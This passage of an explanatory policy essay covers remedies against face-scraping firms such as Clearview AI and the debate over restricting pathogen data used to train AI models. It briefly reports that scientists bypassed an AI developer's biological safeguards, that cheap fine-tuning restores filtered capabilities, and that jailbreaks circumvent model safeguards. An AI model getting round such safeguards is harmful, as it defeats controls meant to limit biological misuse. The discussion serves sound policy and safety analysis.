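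But the ban is narrow. It covers databases for recognising people, so it clearly applies to the reference data behind a face search. Whether it applies to training data is less certain, because a developer could use a collection like MS-Celeb-1M only to teach a network how to compare faces. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover scraping photos to train a model that generates imaginary people. The ban also does not cover voice recordings or scientific papers.

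The ban also has the same geographical weakness as the fines. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results used there, so a company that keeps its service out of Europe may avoid the ban while continuing to collect Europeans' photos. The ban should work better against European start-ups that want to copy Clearview and European police forces that want to use it.

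### Orders to delete a trained model

The remedies described so far did not affect trained models. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. The most relevant example is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to train a face recognition system. It agreed to delete the photos from closed accounts and any face recognition models developed with users' photos.

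Since then, the FTC has obtained similar terms from a weight-loss company that collected children's data without parental permission. In 2023, it also obtained them from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to stop using face recognition for security for five years.

Making a company delete its model, and not only the photos used to train it, takes away what the company gained from the data. But a company with other data can train a replacement. Everalbum had already closed its photo app and renamed itself Paravision when the FTC announced the settlement, and it said its newest face recognition model used none of the app's photos. The order may have done the company little harm, and the company could still build face recognition.

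These cases also depended on how a company treated its own customers. The FTC could show that Everalbum had broken promises to people who used its app. Clearview made no such promises to the people whose photos it scraped, so a similar case against a scraper would need a different legal argument. The remedy would also be much weaker for an open-weight model, because other people would keep the copies they had downloaded.

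### American rulings on scraping public pages

US law places few general limits on scraping pages that anyone can open. In the leading case, a company called hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2022 that this probably did not violate the main US law against hacking, because visitors do not need permission to open a page that requires no password.

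But later that year, a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. A website can therefore sometimes use a contract to stop scraping that hacking law allows.

A breach-of-contract claim works only if the scraper agreed to the contract. In January 2024, a California judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. That May, another judge dismissed a similar lawsuit by X, reasoning that X could not use its terms to control copying of posts that belonged to its users. These were trial court decisions, so other judges do not have to follow them.

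Website owners have also sued under a law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. In October 2025, Reddit used it against Perplexity and several companies that supply scraped search results. If judges accept this use of the law, bypassing a site's block on crawlers would be illegal even for a company that never agreed to the site's terms.

Scraped data still carries legal risk. In Hamilton's account, nobody accused Clearview of hacking, and the objectors could not name a statute that its current practices clearly violated. Yet Clearview had to give up its private customers, because BIPA regulates the measurements it computed from the photos. In the United States, laws about particular uses of data have so far restricted face search more than laws about collecting data.

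### What each remedy changed

The cases can be compared by what happened to the data, its copies, models trained on it and any service that depended on it.

| Remedy | Data | Copies held by others | Trained models | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the two face and person datasets | Gone from the official sites | Still in use | Still online for MS-Celeb-1M | No known effect |
| Cleaning of LAION-5B | Replaced in eight months | Cleaning was voluntary | Unchanged | No known effect |
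| European orders against Clearview AI | No proof of deletion | No effect | No known effect | No EU customers, by its own account |
| ACLU settlement | Opt-out for Illinois residents | No effect | No known effect | No private customers |
| FTC deletion orders | Deletion required | Limited effect | Deletion required | Company must retrain or stop |

The remedies worked best when someone had power over a company that wanted to keep doing business. Clearview could ignore a French regulator, but not an American court that could enforce its orders. Dataset makers had no such power over the researchers who had downloaded their files, and no central list of those researchers.

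Action against one company also leaves its competitors in business. The man who photographed Anna in the street cannot buy a search from Clearview, but he can still upload her photo to PimEyes, a face search website that sells subscriptions to the public.

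## Arguments for and against restricting public data

Fines and withdrawals come after data has spread, and they rarely reverse the spread. That is a reason to restrict data earlier, but a restriction imposed before anyone has misused the data mostly affects people who would never misuse it, such as students, doctors and security engineers. Nobody has measured both the harm such a restriction prevents and the useful work it stops, so people argue from principles, precedents and partial evidence. The debate is most developed in biology, where a single misuse could be catastrophic.

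### When a capability is worth restricting

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures such as prosecution, but they would restrict a capability itself when those measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can reduce misuse without much effect on legitimate use.

Anderljung and Hazell use toxic chemicals as one example. In 2021 two researchers used a drug-discovery program, built with public data and software, to list more than 40,000 candidate toxins in a few hours on an old laptop. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers keep such programs on their own servers, block highly toxic results, and let scientists apply for approval if they need those results, for instance to develop antidotes. They think controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more.

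Fraudulent emails tailored to one person are a harder case. They can look just like marketing emails, so a model that couldn't write them would be bad at ordinary business writing too.

By these standards, the case for restricting the photos and recordings used to train face and voice systems is weak. Almost any large collection can be used for training, and later measures sometimes work. For example, a settlement stopped Clearview AI from selling to private companies without requiring anyone to withdraw a training set. Databases of scraped faces are a better target for restriction, because their main purpose is to identify people.

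Biology also has a later checkpoint, because companies that make DNA to order can screen both the customer and the sequence. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, Edward You (2026) recalls helping to write the 2010 US guidance on this screening as an FBI agent. He writes that officials got fairly good at listing dangerous sequences but did much less to understand what customers intended. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a CRS briefing for the US Congress, cites a NIST warning that AI could design dangerous DNA that current screening tools would miss. Screening is therefore useful, but not reliable enough to make earlier restrictions unnecessary.

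### Information hazards and decisions that can't be undone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it, a definition Hagendorff (2019) quotes in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*. An accurate method for doing something dangerous can't be countered with a correction, as a false rumour can.

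Information hazards can also have benefits, so the label alone doesn't settle whether to restrict them. For example, measurements of which mutations help a virus evade antibodies could help both an attacker and a vaccine designer. Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards is more useful in practice. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen, which a laboratory can keep secret. With an idea hazard, just learning that something is possible creates a risk, and that is much harder to keep secret.

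Hagendorff also points out that researchers can choose how much of a result to share. He lists eight levels, from a bare idea through a detailed paper and training data to a finished product. The less they share, the more expertise someone else needs to reproduce the work. AI agents that can fill in missing steps presumably make this protection weaker than it was in 2019.

The argument for caution before publishing data is that nobody can take it back afterward. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

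Restricting data matters for open-weight models because developers have sometimes justified releasing weights by citing their filtering of the training data, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Experiments on protein models found that the ability lost through filtering could be restored with public sequences for less than $100. The justification therefore depends heavily on whether attackers can get the data. If they can't, a filtered model is much safer to release, so restricting a little data might allow developers to be more open with their models.

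Waiting also has a cost. Suppose a laboratory can publish a dataset now, or first spend a year testing whether it gives AI models a dangerous ability. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, $H$ the net harm of publishing it in that case, and $b$ the benefit lost by delaying a harmless dataset for a year. If the test is reliable, waiting is better when:

$$pH>(1-p)\,b$$

If $H$ is 10,000 times $b$, a probability $p$ of about one in 10,000 is enough to justify the delay. But nobody has a good estimate of $p$, the test could be wrong, and a one-year delay could easily become permanent.

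### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people.

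US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. In December it recommended leaving out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board did not intend to withhold those details from people with a legitimate need for them. About 40 flu researchers also paused such work for a year.

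After a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its position, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). The board said that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance of the virus, and that international cooperation on flu depends on sharing information, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

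Board member Ken Berns gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. There was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would set one up. Export rules in both countries were another obstacle, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

Conditions for restricting data were unusually good in this case, because few people had the full manuscripts, both journals cooperated, and the board at first agreed. Restriction still failed, partly because the only workable choices were to give the details to everyone or to almost no one. The idea itself could no longer be kept secret, since Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment had worked.

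### Five levels of access to pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would give scientists a choice between publishing data openly and withholding it. It would sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | Data covered | Main condition for access |
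|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None |
| BDL-1 | Data that could teach a model general patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Verified identity |
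| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

Most of the data above BDL-1 links a genetic difference to its effect. This data includes annotated sequences, laboratory measurements of how viral proteins bind to human cells, and results from infected animals. At the two highest levels, scientists would run their programs in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system, instead of downloading the data. Staff would check what leaves the system, and scientists could not take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data.

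Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board's rules would specify the virus families, measurements and quantities of data at each level. The scientist leading a project would classify it before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover privately funded research, which US biosafety policy often does not.

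These rules would cover only newly created data. Existing virus sequences are already in public databases and on many computers, whereas the results of a new experiment start in one laboratory, which needed money and skill to produce them. An official can identify that laboratory and set conditions before it shares the data.

How much restricting data achieves depends on whether an attacker needs new data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model mostly learns abilities closely related to its training data, and that measurements of what viruses do are especially important. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. The filtering experiments on protein models only partly support the assumption, because fine-tuning on non-viral proteins restored some of the missing ability on viral ones. Controls at BDL-1 would probably achieve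 the least, because new sequences would add little to the millions already public.

The proposal has less formal support than some coverage suggests. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed data controls in general, which is easier to agree on than the framework's five specific levels.

### The cost to medicine and defence

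The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were more worried about restricting too much. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), their report, argues that nobody can reliably identify in advance the data points that teach a model to make dangerous predictions. Data that helps a model predict greater virulence may also help it confirm that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which the Academies consider impractical and likely to hinder research. Anthropic later made a similar judgement that broad filtering would sacrifice too much useful science.

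The Academies want the government to fund more public biological data and to follow an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies would watch for particular datasets and assess the risk when one appears. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, agencies would test whether AI models could predict or design virulence.

These positions are fairly close. The National Academies object to removing large amounts of data from training, while Bloomfield and colleagues would let approved scientists train models on the restricted data. The datasets that the Academies want agencies to watch also closely resemble those at BDL-3 and BDL-4. The two sides disagree mainly about when to restrict data. An agency following the if-then strategy might not discover that a dataset was dangerous until it was already public, whereas the BDL system would restrict scientists'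 use of some datasets that turned out to be harmless.

Approved access can also be slow or too limited to be useful. Scientists who want human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health sometimes wait months for a committee's decision, and have little chance of appeal. The agency's All of Us health research program is easier to use, because it approves people and institutions instead of reviewing every request. But it does not let anyone remove a machine-learning model trained on its data, so the Academies doubt it is a suitable example for AI training. To avoid such problems, Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines, appeals and publicly funded computing, but nobody has yet shown that a trusted research environment can handle very large training runs.

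Delays would matter most in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine developers were using data on its spike protein well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide that the COVID-19 outbreak was significant before anyone knew how far it would spread.

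An automatic exception could solve the problem of speed, but it would give up some of the security that the rules were meant to provide. For instance, restrictions could end as soon as a new virus caused a cluster of human cases, unless the board reimposed them. Data on a virus known to spread among people would then stay public after the outbreak.

In computer security, the loss to defenders is more direct, because they need the same skills as attackers. Restricting security data makes sense only if attackers lose more than defenders. That is doubtful when attackers can choose an unrestricted model and a hospital's software team has to use the models its employer approves.

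### People who already have the data

Restricting new data collection does not affect data that has already been collected. If a government banned face scraping without enforcing deletion, Clearview AI would keep its 70 billion pictures, while a new competitor would start with none. Crawler blocking similarly disadvantages researchers and small developers. In Owens' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, says that drug companies already keep much of their data private. New rules on biological data would mainly affect universities and research institutes, which usually publish theirs.

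Restrictions meant to prevent misuse partly aim to reduce the number of holders, because a regulator can inspect ten companies more easily than ten thousand anonymous downloaders. This argument holds only if the regulator supervises those companies, and the unpaid European fines show that supervision can be difficult. Subsidised access would help keep small laboratories from falling behind. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared research environment, with user fees covering some of its running costs.

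Another objection is that careful developers will restrict themselves while others carry on. That is largely true of filtering, since few developers of biological models document any safeguards. Control at the source is different, because even a developer who ignores every rule can't train on unreleased data. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from a US commission on biotechnology, describes China as exploiting public biological data from around the world. If so, withholding a dangerous dataset would restrict Chinese developers as well as American ones.

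But a laboratory in another country could run the same experiment and publish the results. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Anderljung and Hazell argue more modestly that, without full agreement, reducing the number of people able to cause harm is still worthwhile even if some remain.

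### Filtering as a tool for censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that safety researchers are improving methods that governments and companies can use to control what people learn. A filter that removes virology could also remove the history of a massacre. Keyword filters can suppress particular facts or events, while classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Better language models are making classifiers easier to build.

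AI training data is already being censored. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* reporting that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material from training data and compile lists of politically sensitive keywords. Some Western models also omit information when prompted in Simplified Chinese, though their developers did not choose this, because censorship has shaped the Chinese text available for training. Restricting data at its source affects every later model, so it appeals to biosecurity researchers but is also useful to censors.

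One reply is that governments don't need this research. They can ban a foreign model or block a website, and a crude keyword filter can remove most references to a protest. Filtering before training is also the most demanding way to censor a model, because it requires control over the whole training process. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments have other methods. But a filter can be harder to detect than a ban, since users may not realise anything is missing.

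Disclosure is a better safeguard. A developer could publish the subjects it filters and the model's scores on neighbouring subjects, but show the full list of terms only to independent auditors. Publishing everything would be risky for hazardous subjects because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, a safeguard often works better when attackers don't know its details. Ball and Hackemann also propose audits, standard tests for suppressed information, and a market with many competing models.

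Safety researchers want filters that nobody can reverse after downloading a model, but such filters could also make censorship harder to undo. A method that permanently kept a model from learning one subject would probably work on others. At present, a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can restore some missing knowledge, which helps an attacker but would also help a dissident repair a censored model. Ball and Hackemann describe a similar argument from people who value jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as insurance against censorship, but they do not share its conclusion that safety research should stop.

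### A filtered model and a full one

A developer can reduce the harm to science by following O'Brien's suggestion to give the public a filtered model and let vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, use a full version on the developer's servers.

Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff formula shows why this might change the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm from a capability is a tenth of its benefit, and that filtering prevents 40% of the harm but loses 5% of the benefit. The product is below 1, so the filter does more harm than good:

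$$0.1\times\frac{40}{5}=0.8$$

Now suppose that a full version for vetted users recovers four-fifths of the lost benefit, while a few attackers get through the vetting and reduce the harm prevented to 36%:

$$0.1\times\frac{36}{1}=3.6$$

The filter is now worthwhile, even though it prevents slightly less harm. This result depends on the developer being able to identify the people who would otherwise lose most of the benefit. That is plausible for specialised virology but much less so for computer security, where students and volunteers maintain important software.

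Some companies already limit what most users can do with a model. Owens reports that Anthropic does not offer general access to protein design and certain other biological research abilities in its most capable model.

Vetting will exclude some legitimate users. CRS describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards, including its regional restrictions. The company did not assert that they intended harm. A system that relies on a university's approval would also disadvantage independent researchers and those in countries the developer doesn't serve.

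Offering both a full version of a model and a filtered public one solves much of the problem of lost science, but it does not make the public version's filtering any harder to undo. An open-weight developer also has to keep the full version closed, and that version becomes an attractive target for theft.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

The H5N1 dispute involved both kinds of disagreement. Of 577 confirmed human cases, 340 had been fatal, or 59%. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts an argument over whether that figure was far too high because nobody had counted mild infections. Some researchers thought 1% to 2% of exposed people had been infected, which would make the virus much less deadly than it seemed. Others defended a death rate of 30% to 80%. Better blood surveys could have helped to answer this factual question.

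The board first concluded that the potential harm of publishing exceeded the benefit. To decide this, it had to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against likelier but smaller gains in surveillance. People who agreed on the death rate and on those probabilities could still weigh the harm and benefit differently, and so disagree about whether to publish.

Several current disagreements are also factual. Researchers could test whether models need measurements of viruses to become dangerous, or whether sequences are enough, by training models with and without each kind of data. They could also measure how long approved scientists wait for access and how often they abandon a project. It is much harder to measure how many potential attackers a restriction stops, because people who are deterred leave little evidence.

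Where people place the burden of proof depends on their values. Pannu told Axios that it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even without knowing whether or when they will happen. The National Academies' strategy is to leave data open by default and look for evidence of a dangerous capability. Some libertarians go further and doubt that developers should ever decide what adults may learn. More experiments might lead Pannu and the Academies to agree on which datasets to restrict, but they would not persuade someone who objects to anyone restricting data.
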